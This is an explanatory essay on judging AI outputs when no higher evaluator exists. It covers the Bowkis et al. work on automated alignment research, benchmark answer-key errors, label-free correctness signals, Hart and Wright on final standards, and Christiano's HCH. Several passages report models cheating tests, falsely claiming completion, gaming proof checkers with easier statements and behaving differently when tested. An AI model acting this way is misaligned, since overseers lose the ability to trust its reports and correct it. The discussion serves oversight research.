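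The false-positive rates still describe how people reacted to these particular models, but it is now unclear how often ordinary training produces such models. For questions about the highest evaluator, the bug is more interesting than the intended experiment. A reward model judging answers about a story it can't read is in much the same position as a highest evaluator with a blind spot, except that researchers could fix the reward model by giving it the story. In the rerun with the full stories, the model being trained improved by getting more answers right, which is encouraging for evaluators that have the relevant information.

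### What reviewers are left with

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this worry to a case where the reviewers really would be the highest evaluators. They examine a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on making AI safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system is not *scheming* (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be persuasive and badly wrong even if the agents have no intention of sabotaging it.

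Their argument concerns what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even if they can't define a bus. Judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable model is fuzzy and hard to supervise. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the agents learn to avoid the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers miss.

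A made-up example shows what this does and doesn't imply. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 100 errors and miss 100. Suppose training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, which leaves 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 18 of these and miss 82. The share of errors they miss has risen from 50% to 82%, but the number they miss has fallen from 100 to 82, so the work has improved.

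The result is different if training also turns some obvious errors into subtle ones. If 30 of the obvious errors come back in a subtle form, the work contains 10 obvious errors and 120 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 21 and miss 109, which is more than they missed at the start. Yet they can hardly tell the two cases apart, because the number of errors they find falls from 100 to about 20 in both. The number of missed errors therefore depends on whether training removes mistakes or disguises them, and Wen and colleagues and their critics disagree about which it does.

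Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents may make mistakes no human would make, such as putting the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the model under test can see, and that agents may produce more research than anyone can review properly. Some of that research, they add, may rest on arguments people can't follow.

Science has often recovered from poor judgment because later work exposed the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists gave it up after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology. In AI safety, the decisive test of an over-optimistic assessment may be to deploy the system, which could cause a catastrophe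 that leaves no chance to revise the assessment. These errors are not strictly undetectable, and many belong to the mildest grade, failures that events will reveal, but waiting for those events would be too dangerous.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers as evidence that today's systems already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The developers could count these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, so any apparent success had to be false. The figures show what the models do when they can't succeed honestly, not how often they produce false successes on tasks where nobody knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

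The proposed experiments also need known correct answers to check against. One option is to use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching. Another is to give agents the early records of a research project that finished after their training cutoff, and see whether they reach the researchers' conclusions. Here the better evaluator is the same field a year or two later, so the method works only for questions that the field has since settled.

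### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes people treat a standard as final and then discover that it contains mistakes. FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced in June 2026 that an update had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

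AI models helped expose the errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models found faults in two problems and had to give several of the models credit they had been denied. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's summary, states that all models scored higher on the corrected set while the rankings stayed broadly the same. If so, the models had been losing marks because of the benchmark's faults.

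The benchmark existed to grade AI models, and AI models helped find its mistakes. This was correction from below as far as noticing the errors goes, but Epoch relied on people to confirm them. Confirmation is much easier in mathematics than in most subjects, because a person who could never have found an error may be able to follow the argument that exposes it. If a model flagged an error in moral advice, reviewers would have nothing comparable to check.

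The original answer key had seemed to be the best standard available, but mathematicians working with AI turned out to be a better one. By definition, then, the key was not the highest evaluator, and its correction shows that people can be wrong about which evaluator is. A weaker or merely different evaluator may reveal such a mistake. The 42% is strikingly high for problems that experts had vetted, but it counts only the errors that the new review found. The number of errors still in the corrected set is unknown, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in other benchmarks.

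### Signals that need no better evaluator

When no answer key exists, people can still compare evaluators with each other. If two models give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 20 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 20 errors between them. But disagreement sets no upper limit on the errors, because both models may also be wrong on the 80 questions where they agree.

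*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) turns disagreement between models into a score. One model answers a question, and a second model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The score is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose the first model is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War and confidently answers 1942. If the answer is a single token and the second model gives it a probability of 0.02, the score is 1/0.02 = 50. An answer with a probability of 0.8 would score 1.25.

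On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right answer about 73% of the time. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This is expected, because a model that is confidently wrong shows no uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be more capable than the first. Across pairs of models, Gorbett and Jana found no significant relation between the gap in accuracy and how well the disagreement score worked on MMLU. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, however, a model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide.

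Computing this score doesn't require the correct answers, but Gorbett and Jana needed them to find out that it works. On questions that no available evaluator can judge, a user would have to assume that disagreement still correlates with error as it did on the tests.

Agreement between reviewers can also be used to estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a report, another independently finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer finds about half of all errors, which makes the total about 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so the estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer could notice. If the report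 also contained 200 of those, the estimate would still be 100.

A different approach uses experts who can't identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can tell that the problem isn't the heart. The paper calls a verdict that rules out an answer a *complementary label*. In its protocol, each question has K possible answers, each with its own specialist, and a randomly chosen specialist judges whether the answer in their field is correct.

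When the specialist rules an answer out, a system with the right answer always avoids that option, while a system with a wrong answer picks it one time in K − 1 on average. If A is the system's accuracy and q is the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option, then 1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

For example, if a system avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary labels, which give the full answer. In this example, about 386 complementary labels are as informative as 100 ordinary ones.

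The specialists could have graded the system together, by elimination, but none could have done so alone. The method therefore relies on the join of the evaluators, from the earlier partition model, without having to assemble them all for every question. It also has the limits that the specialists share. If none of the K answers is right, every specialist would correctly rule out their own, but each question goes to only one of them, so nobody notices that all the answers are wrong. The formula would then give a system that always picks one of four wrong options an estimated accuracy of 25%, when the true figure is zero. And if cardiologists as a profession fail to recognise some heart condition, a system that diagnoses it correctly will lose marks for doing so.

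None of these methods can reveal an error that all the evaluators share. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is safe but rest on the same assumption about how such systems work. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten were misleading would be one in ten billion. If instead they are all misleading exactly when the shared assumption is false, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. The papers agree in both cases, and reading them more carefully may not reveal which case it is. Physicists who believed in the aether also agreed with each other, and a new measurement and a new theory changed their minds.

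## Whether the final evaluator finds the right answer or makes it right

Physicists who believed in the aether were wrong about light even when nobody could correct them. The organisers of a lottery, however, can't miss the true winner, because drawing a ticket makes it the winner. What it means for the highest evaluator to fail depends on whether its verdicts are right or wrong independently of the evaluator, like the physicists' theory, or make an answer right, like the draw.

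### Having the last word

H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) compares a supreme court to the scorer in a game. The players first keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can, and then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. A drunk or dishonest scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved, and the run will count. But the ruling is still wrong, because the scoring rule hasn't changed and the scorer's job is to apply it. Allowing appeals doesn't remove this risk, because appeals have to end with someone who can also be wrong.

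Hart contrasts this with a game he calls *scorer's discretion*, in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer's rulings are final here too, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are right. The two games could produce identical scoresheets. But a cricketer who announces the score is applying the scoring rule unofficially, and can criticise the scorer for misapplying it, while a player in scorer's discretion can only predict the next ruling. Hart adds that cricket would turn into scorer's discretion if the scorer ignored the rule often enough and the players accepted it.

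In AI training, people who rate answers for accuracy are trying to apply a rule, as a cricket scorer does, but a reward model that learns to predict their ratings is like a player in scorer's discretion. If the raters regularly mistake a certain kind of false answer for a true one, predicting that mistake counts as correct for the reward model.

Justice Robert Jackson also separated finality from correctness, in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953). The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*, a history of the case, describes four black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina who argued that racism had tainted the selection of their juries. The Court had to decide when federal judges could re-examine such convictions. Jackson wrote of his own court that "we are infallible only because we are final". He was joking that the Court looks infallible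 because no higher court can reverse it, not making a literal claim, which would turn the law into a game of scorer's discretion. He had just said that a super-Supreme Court, if there were one, would overturn a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts.

Jackson also wrote that reversal by a higher court doesn't prove that justice is better done, because different judges have different outlooks. Evaluator-relative failure consists of a stronger evaluator rejecting what a weaker one approved, and if the rejection only reflects a difference in outlook, it's unclear why anyone should call it a failure. In one of the cases the Court decided together, North Carolina's supreme court had refused to consider an appeal because the prisoners completed it one day after the sixty-day limit. The U.S. Supreme Court held that missing the deadline barred them from federal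 review as well. That ruling was final even though the extra day had no bearing on whether the juries were fair.

Kristan argues in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* that Hart's distinction leads to a contradiction, because it is sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. If a final court wrongly orders a tenant to pay £1,000, it is legally correct for a bailiff to collect money that the tenant doesn't legally owe. A natural reply is that the court misapplied a rule about debts, while the bailiff followed a separate rule about obeying courts. Kristan tries three ways of removing the contradiction and concludes that none supports Hart's distinction. The reply seems good enough at least in cricket, where the false run counts even though the batsman never moved.

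### Evidential and constitutive standards

Let E be an evaluator, F a quality such as soundness, and C the conditions under which E's verdict counts, such as having enough time.

- E is an *evidential standard* for F if something other than E's verdict settles whether a thing is F, and the verdict is evidence about it.
- E is a *constitutive standard* for F if a thing is F because E, under conditions C, judges it to be F. There is no further fact for the verdict to match.

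The distinction comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. They disagree about whether the gods love these acts because the acts are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how the philosopher Crispin Wright turned this "Euthyphro contrast" into a general test. The question can't be settled by showing that the evaluator's verdicts always match the facts, because they would match on either view.

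John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) distinguishes three kinds of procedural justice. In *perfect* procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, if two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut and the other choose. In *imperfect* procedural justice, there is an independent standard but no procedure that is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no trial procedure always does. In *pure* procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a result is fair simply because the procedure was followed properly, as in a lottery.

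Only the pure kind of procedure is constitutive, meaning that it makes its result right. Cutting and choosing may never go wrong, but equal shares were the goal before the procedure began. Even a constitutive procedure can go wrong if somebody rigs the draw. So a constitutive standard rules out mistaken verdicts only when its conditions hold, and whether they hold is an ordinary question of fact.

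Wright states the match as follows: if C holds, then x is F if and only if E judges that x is F. He takes E's judgment to determine what is F, and not merely to track it, only if four requirements are met:

1. Anyone who understands F can know that the statement is true without gathering evidence.
2. C is specific. It can't amount to "whatever E needs in order to be right".
3. C doesn't presuppose any facts about which things are F.
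4. Nothing explains the first three better than the idea that E's judgment determines what is F.

Pain fails the fourth requirement. People are reliable about their own pain because they feel it, and judging that they are in pain doesn't create it. In Wright's view, colour passes all four if the observer has normal eyesight, good light and a clear view. Shape fails the first, because careful measurement overrules how a thing looks, and we know only from experience that the two usually agree.

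Moral judgment fails for a different reason. Wright's example is whether a man's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge must know the man's motives and the remark's likely consequences, and reason carefully. But a careful, well-informed judge might still have terrible values, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable. Who counts as morally suitable is itself a moral question, so the conditions presuppose some of the facts that the judgment was meant to determine.

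A panel that judges research would have the same problem. We could give its members a month and require them to read the raw data and vote separately. These conditions are specific and don't assume anything about which research is good, but a panel could meet them and still judge badly. If we also require good judgment about research, we assume the standard that the panel was supposed to supply. More ambitious candidates for highest evaluator also need such conditions. They include HCH, in which a person answers questions with help from copies of themselves who have the same help, and ideal-observer theories, which define what is right by the reactions of a perfectly informed judge.

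Wright puts the conditions at the front of his statement because of cases like the chameleon. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room, and when someone turns on the light to judge its colour, it turns green. The judgment settles what colour it is in the light, but not what colour it was in the dark. Similarly, a constitutive panel settles nothing about outputs it never examines. An AI system that behaves differently when people are testing it would be like the chameleon.

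### The dilemma at the top

The distinction creates a problem for anyone who hopes to define failure without mentioning a target:

1. Some evaluator E is the highest, so no available evaluator can correct it.
2. Either something other than E's verdict settles whether an output succeeds, or E's verdict settles it.
3. In the first case E is evidential. If E approves a failure, only the target makes it a failure, because no stronger evaluator is available to reject it.
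4. In the second case E is constitutive, and nothing that E approves under the right conditions can be a failure.
5. So either the evaluator hierarchy hasn't replaced the target, or failure at the top is impossible by definition.

In the bridge example, the panel approved both the sound design D1 and the flawed D2. If the panel is evidential, meaning its approval is only evidence that a design is good, then it was wrong about D2, judged by the strength of the bridge. If the panel is constitutive, meaning its approval makes a design good, then the two designs are equally good.

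A passage in section 258 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) makes the second option look worse. He imagines someone who writes a sign in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs. The diarist has nothing to go on except the impression that this is the same sensation as before. Wittgenstein argues that there is no criterion of correctness here and "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so we can't talk about "right" at all. According to *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, the reasoning is that a sign has a meaning only if some uses of it are correct and others incorrect. A similar problem arises if a constitutive judge approves an essay on Monday and rejects an identical copy on Tuesday. If any verdict is right because the judge gave it, neither verdict was a mistake, and praising the judge for approving good essays is empty.

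A bigger panel may not help. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright describes his 1980 reading of this passage. He distinguishes the uses of a word that one speaker finds natural, the uses that other competent or expert speakers find natural, and the uses that are correct whatever anyone is inclined to say. He took Wittgenstein's argument to threaten the third kind, even for a whole community. On this reading, panel members can correct each other, but the panel as a whole is in the diarist's position. Wright tried to explain facts about meaning as depending partly on speakers' judgments, rather than conclude that there are no such facts, but he now regards that project as misguided.

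But the worry doesn't apply to every constitutive standard. Even if colour depends on human judgment, someone who judges a white shirt under a yellow lamp can get its colour wrong. If the essay judge has to be rested but was exhausted on Tuesday, Tuesday's verdict doesn't count. Wittgenstein's objection applies fully only when the conditions for judging are so loose that any verdict counts. When a judge meets strict conditions and still gives conflicting verdicts, there may be no fact about which is right.

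The first option has a different problem because it requires a target that no evaluator can consult, and for some subjects people doubt that there is one. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, suggests testing a supposed fact by asking what it would explain besides people's belief in it. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish stay near the bottom, why a visitor slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. The flaw in D2 would pass this test, since it could explain cracks and strain-gauge readings whether or not anyone understood them. A flaw in moral advice seems to explain only what follows from someone recognising it. Wright also compares judgments to photographs. If two photographs of one scene conflict, something was wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. But he doubts that when two people disagree about mercy killing,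 at least one of them must have reasoned badly or missed something.

These considerations count against treating moral facts like facts about steel, but Wright concedes that they won't persuade someone who thinks morality depends on God's will or on social utility. He thinks the answer is clearer for humour, because it makes no sense to call a situation funny in a way that no human could ever recognise. So an evaluator of bridges is evidential and an evaluator of jokes is plausibly constitutive, while philosophers disagree about an evaluator of advice.

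Wright also offers a notion of truth that might make the choice less stark. A claim is *superassertible* if some state of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone enlarges or improves that information. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had identified truth with what people could justify once they had all the relevant information. Superassertibility doesn't require inquiry to have an end. If moral truth is superassertibility, today's highest evaluator can be wrong, because further information could overturn its verdict. Yet this account doesn't appeal to a target beyond human standards of justification.

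This is a version of the first option in which possible evaluations define the target. It explains what it would mean for the highest evaluator to be mistaken, but nobody can carry out every possible improvement, so the target is still out of reach. It also matters which changes count as improvements. Wright allows that moral standards may be self-refining and gradually converge, but also that they may belong to a particular culture or period. If they are local, two panels could reach opposite verdicts, each of which survives all further scrutiny by that panel's own standards.

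### A metre, a kilogram and a proof

Some real standards seem to make an answer right without being puzzling. Wittgenstein remarks in section 50 of *Philosophical Investigations* that the standard metre in Paris is the one thing we can call neither one metre long nor not one metre long. Saul Kripke replied in *Naming and Necessity* that the bar would have been longer than a metre if someone had heated it. In his view, "one metre" names a length, and the bar only picked out that length.

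The standard for the metre could originally be wrong. French scientists in the 1790s wanted the metre to be one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but the platinum bar they made was about 0.2 millimetres too short. In the 1870s an international commission kept the bar's length anyway and dropped the connection with the Earth, which made that length correct by definition.

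For the kilogram, by contrast, the final evaluator made the answer right. From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder in a vault near Paris. After about a century, comparisons showed that most of its official copies had gained mass relative to it, typically around 50 micrograms. By definition, the prototype was exactly right and the copies were too heavy. If the prototype had actually lost 50 micrograms, everything else would officially have gained 50 micrograms per kilogram, so an unchanged one-tonne boulder would have become 50 milligrams heavier. The comparisons couldn't show whether the prototype or the copies had changed, because a balance measures only the difference between two masses.

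The prototype couldn't have the wrong mass in kilograms, because it defined the kilogram, but metrologists (scientists who study measurement) could object that it made a poor unit. Physicists have good reason to think that a carbon atom's mass stays constant, but it would appear to change if measured in a unit that drifted. Since 2019 the definition has rested on a fixed value for the Planck constant, a fundamental constant of quantum physics. Before the change, the responsible committee had asked for at least three independent experiments to agree closely on that constant. Metrologists now have to measure the old cylinder to find its mass, which is still one kilogram as nearly as anyone can tell.

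A proof checker can settle part of a mathematical question and leave the rest open. In the programming language Lean, people can write a theorem and its proof so that a small program can check every step against fixed rules. The rules are constitutive, because a formal proof is a text that follows them. The program is evidential, because it might contain a bug, though it is extremely reliable and people can test it against other checkers. But the program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

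Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. They write in Lean that for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most two, but they forget to say that p and q must be different. Lean will then accept a very short proof that uses any one prime larger than N as both p and q, so that they differ by zero. This proof is valid for the statement they wrote, but it proves nothing about twin primes.

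A Lean proof still saves readers a lot of work, because they can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof. But if developers let an AI system write both the statement and the proof, and reward it whenever Lean accepts the result, training will favour statements that look like the intended theorem but are easier to prove. A reader has to understand the theorem to notice the difference.

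### Who decides that a standard needs replacing

The kilogram suggests a middle position, in which people let a standard define the right answer for some purpose and replace it if it serves that purpose badly. While the metal cylinder defined the kilogram, its mass was one kilogram by definition, but anyone could still argue that science needed a better standard. A city could likewise give its panel of engineers the final say on which bridges may open, and still reform the panel if a bridge that met its standard collapsed.

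Someone then has to judge whether the standard serves its purpose, and that judge faces the same dilemma. If a higher body makes the judgment, the original evaluator wasn't the highest on everything that mattered. If the panel uses its own methods to review those methods, it may well approve them whether or not they are good.

Neither happened with the kilogram. The copies had no authority over the prototype, and physical theory didn't provide a rival kilogram until the new definition. But the discrepancies, together with what physicists knew about atoms and what laboratories needed from a unit, gave metrologists good reason to replace the prototype. Similarly, cricket players can't change the score, but they can refuse to keep playing under a scorer's rulings. So people may have good grounds for criticising an evaluator as a whole, even if they can't overrule any of its verdicts. This seems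 to be the best reply to the dilemma when a bad standard causes trouble that people can notice without relying on it.

It works less well when the trouble is shared or hidden. If the prototype and all its copies had lost mass at the same rate, comparing them would not have revealed the loss, and metrologists would have had to rely on less precise evidence from other experiments. The purpose can also change along with the standard. Suppose people judge a recommendation system by whether it shows them things they enjoy, and over ten years it changes what they enjoy. They may end up fully satisfied with a feed they would have hated at the start. Their earlier selves would say the system had corrupted their taste, while their later selves would say it had taught them better taste. To decide between them, we would need to know which is the better judge of what the system was for.

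## Amplified human judgment (HCH) as the final evaluator

When two judges disagree, people often trust the one who has thought about the question longer and with better help. Some AI researchers have tried to turn this preference into an exact standard. They describe a way of giving an ordinary person far more time and help than anyone really gets, and treat the verdict that person would reach as final.

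### A deliberation that nobody runs

*A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012), made an early proposal of this kind. Indirect normativity means specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano imagined a person inside a simulation, with a computer of practically unlimited power and as much time as they wanted. Eventually the person would write down a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The AI's goal would be to maximize whatever function the person would write.

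Nobody would have to run the simulation. The deliberation would still have a definite result, just as the googolth digit of π is a definite number even though nobody has calculated it. The AI would have to estimate that result as well as it could. Christiano believed this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

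### Hugh and his copies

Christiano's later proposal, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), replaces one very long deliberation with many short ones. He defined it in a post of that title, which he first published in January 2016 and republished in 2018. In the post, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine. So when Hugh asks the machine for help, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

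Let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult machine M. Then HCH is a machine that satisfies

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH) for every question Q.

HCH appears on both sides of this equation, which causes some trouble later. A version with limited depth avoids it by building the machine one level at a time:

- HCH₀(Q) is Hugh's answer to Q without any help.
- HCHₙ(Q) = H(Q, HCHₙ₋₁) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

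In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth pointed out that HCH is a family of machines, one for each combination of person and thinking time. He added that Hugh's clock has to stop whenever he asks a question, so that he doesn't run out of time while his copies work.

The bridge example included an engineer with an hour, who gave design C a 9 because she missed the fault in its foundations. Suppose she can now consult copies of herself, who also have an hour each. HCH₂ might work like this:

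- Is design C safe? *No.*
  - Can the steel carry the traffic? *Yes.*
  - Can the deck withstand the wind? *Yes.*
  - Can the ground support the foundations? *No.*
    - What strength of ground does the design assume? *200 kilopascals.*
    - What strength does the soil survey report? *Only 90 kilopascals near the east pier.*

Six engineers take part, including the original one. The two at the bottom look up one figure each, the one above them compares the figures, and the engineer at the top rejects the design without opening the soil survey. Together they find a fault that the original engineer missed when she worked alone. They would still approve design D2, which has a flaw that matters only in a certain kind of storm, unless one of them thought to ask about such storms.

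In this version, each consultation is one question and one answer. People now call it *weak HCH*, because Christiano later described a more powerful version, *strong HCH*. In strong HCH, Hugh can hold a conversation with a copy, and messages can contain pointers to other copies. A pointer lets Hugh refer to something too long for him to read. For example, the engineer could send a helper a pointer to a copy who has one chapter of a huge soil survey, and the helper could question that copy about it.

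### Why HCH looked like a definition

HCH seems to give the evaluator hierarchy a fixed top, which the evaluator-relative definition of failure lacked. Once someone has chosen the person, the time limit, the depth and the rules for messages, every question has a definite answer, even if nobody can compute it. An output then fails if HCH would reject it. This definition doesn't mention a true value or a good outcome. Christiano described HCH as "our best way to precisely specify" a person's enlightened judgment.

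He also wrote that HCH had plenty of problems but that he knew of nothing better. Another version of the post, *Humans consulting HCH* on the website Arbital, calls it "a pretty problematic model" with few contenders.

Christiano's more specific doubts concern versions that could be built. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. This system can't be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano didn't know whether it would be as capable or whether it would keep reflecting the person's judgment. If the person is wary of the algorithm's answers, the system is more likely to serve their interests but can do less.

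In another version, an AI system learns to produce the output that a person will score highest, when that person can consult the same system while scoring. The Arbital post compares this with a system that maximizes the score HCH itself would give. The second system seems much more likely to act well, but developers can't train it in the usual way because they can't find out what scores HCH would give. Developers who accept HCH as the highest evaluator therefore have to train on a lower evaluator's scores.

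### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer requires 100 correct sub-answers, and each copy gets its question wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 sub-answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the tree is usually wrong even though each copy is almost always right.

One remedy is to put each question to three copies and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 100 majorities are right is then about 97%.

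This works only if the copies make different mistakes. Perfect copies of Hugh who receive the same question in the same state of mind will all give the same answer, so the chance stays at 37% after a vote. Asking the question in different words may make some of their mistakes independent, but they still share Hugh's education, assumptions and biases. Recchia and colleagues warn that such biases can cause systematic errors when people supervise AI.

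Suppose every copy is wrong on the same 0.1% of questions, and on the rest each copy errs independently 0.9% of the time. A majority vote of three copies then gives the right final answer about 88% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise this above about 90%.

In the partition model from earlier, more copies working on the same question add nothing to the join. Copies working on different questions can add something, because together they can read more than one person could. This is how the engineers found the fault in design C. A tree can therefore make up for Hugh's lack of time, but it can't easily make up for what he would never notice or ask about.

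The harm from errors also depends on the structure of the argument. If the answer needs only most of the 100 sub-answers to be right, an error rate of 1% does almost no harm.

### Objections to the tree

The equation that defines HCH can have many solutions, which mathematicians call *fixed points*. If Hugh always passes his question to the machine and repeats what it says, then any set of answers satisfies the equation. The equation can also have no solution. Suppose someone asks "Will HCH answer no to this question?" and Hugh checks with the machine before answering truthfully. He always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, so he never agrees with the machine that is supposed to imitate him.

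Under Christiano's post, the commenter cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility that there might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives that answer because the next copy gave it, the equation holds. Christiano agreed that there can be a whole class of solutions. He said someone would have to do work to rule out the bad ones, and that he wouldn't count on a method to find the right one by itself.

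Limiting the depth removes the ambiguity, because Hugh's unaided answers determine HCH₀, which determines HCH₁, and so on. But the result may then depend on the depth. If Hugh treats his helper's reply as HCH's answer, the answer to the paradoxical question flips between yes and no with each extra level.

Another solution is for Hugh to ask only questions that are simpler than his own. The commenter Vaniver gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that the first Hugh can't prove but could if he had three smaller results, so he asks for those. His helpers divide their questions further until some copy can prove a result unaided. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, objected that this only gives Hugh the answer sooner than he would have reached it alone. That would still be a large gain if Hugh would have needed a million years.

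Some questions may not divide up like this. *Factored cognition* is the hope that people can do difficult thinking in small pieces, with nobody having to understand the whole. cousin_it asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree has 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ members, or about 1.1 billion, with about three million years of working time between them. Christiano guessed that, if they could use pointers, they could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. The three million years don't remove this limit, because no member has more than a day.

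A little evidence on this question comes from experiments in 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. These results count against factored cognition as practised in those experiments. Better instructions or a much bigger tree might improve the results, but nobody can test the biggest trees.

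Bowkis and colleagues point out that some pieces of the task, such as deciding how relevant an experiment is, will require the same kind of judgment as the whole. Dividing the task helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and they consider it an open question how far this is true of AI safety research. Putting the pieces back together may also be hard. If the pieces are studies that share an assumption, like the ten papers in the earlier example, a Hugh who sees only their conclusions can't tell how far to count them as separate evidence.

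Questions and answers can also mislead the copies of Hugh who read them. A question might contain a persuasive argument for something false, and an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the others. A copy near the bottom might ignore his question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, in words that readers feel they must pass on. If one copy in a million did this, the tree of 1.1 billion copies would produce about 1,100 such messages. Those that reached the top would be the ones people most wanted to repeat, whether or not they were true.

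Hugh could defend himself by accepting only short, simple messages and by having several copies examine anything suspicious in pieces. This makes him harder to manipulate, but it also means he can answer fewer questions. Christiano described the same tradeoff between caution and capability.

The AI researcher Abram Demski objects that if we noticed systematic flaws in how HCH reasons, we couldn't systematically correct them. He would prefer a system that people can correct at every level, including in how it interprets their corrections. One reply is that in a deep enough tree, given enough time, some copies of the human would ask how trees like theirs go wrong, and others would act on what they found.

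The reply is plausible for flaws that Hugh would recognise if someone described them to him. If he tends to ignore base rates, one copy who remembers them can warn the rest. But if Hugh dismisses all criticism from economists, his copies will dismiss it at every level, including when reviewing how the tree deals with criticism. Someone outside the tree could give Hugh new instructions or replace him with a better person, but the outsider would then be correcting HCH, so HCH would not be the highest evaluator.

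### Approximating HCH

Nobody can assemble a billion copies of Hugh, so researchers have looked for ways to get similar answers with AI. In *iterated amplification*, developers first train a model to imitate Hugh's unaided answers. Hugh then answers harder questions with that model's help, and the developers train a second model to imitate those answers. They repeat this process with each new model. If every imitation were perfect, the first model would match HCH₀, the second would match HCH₁, and each further round would add a level. Real models make mistakes, and these can carry over because each new model learns from answers that relied on the previous one.

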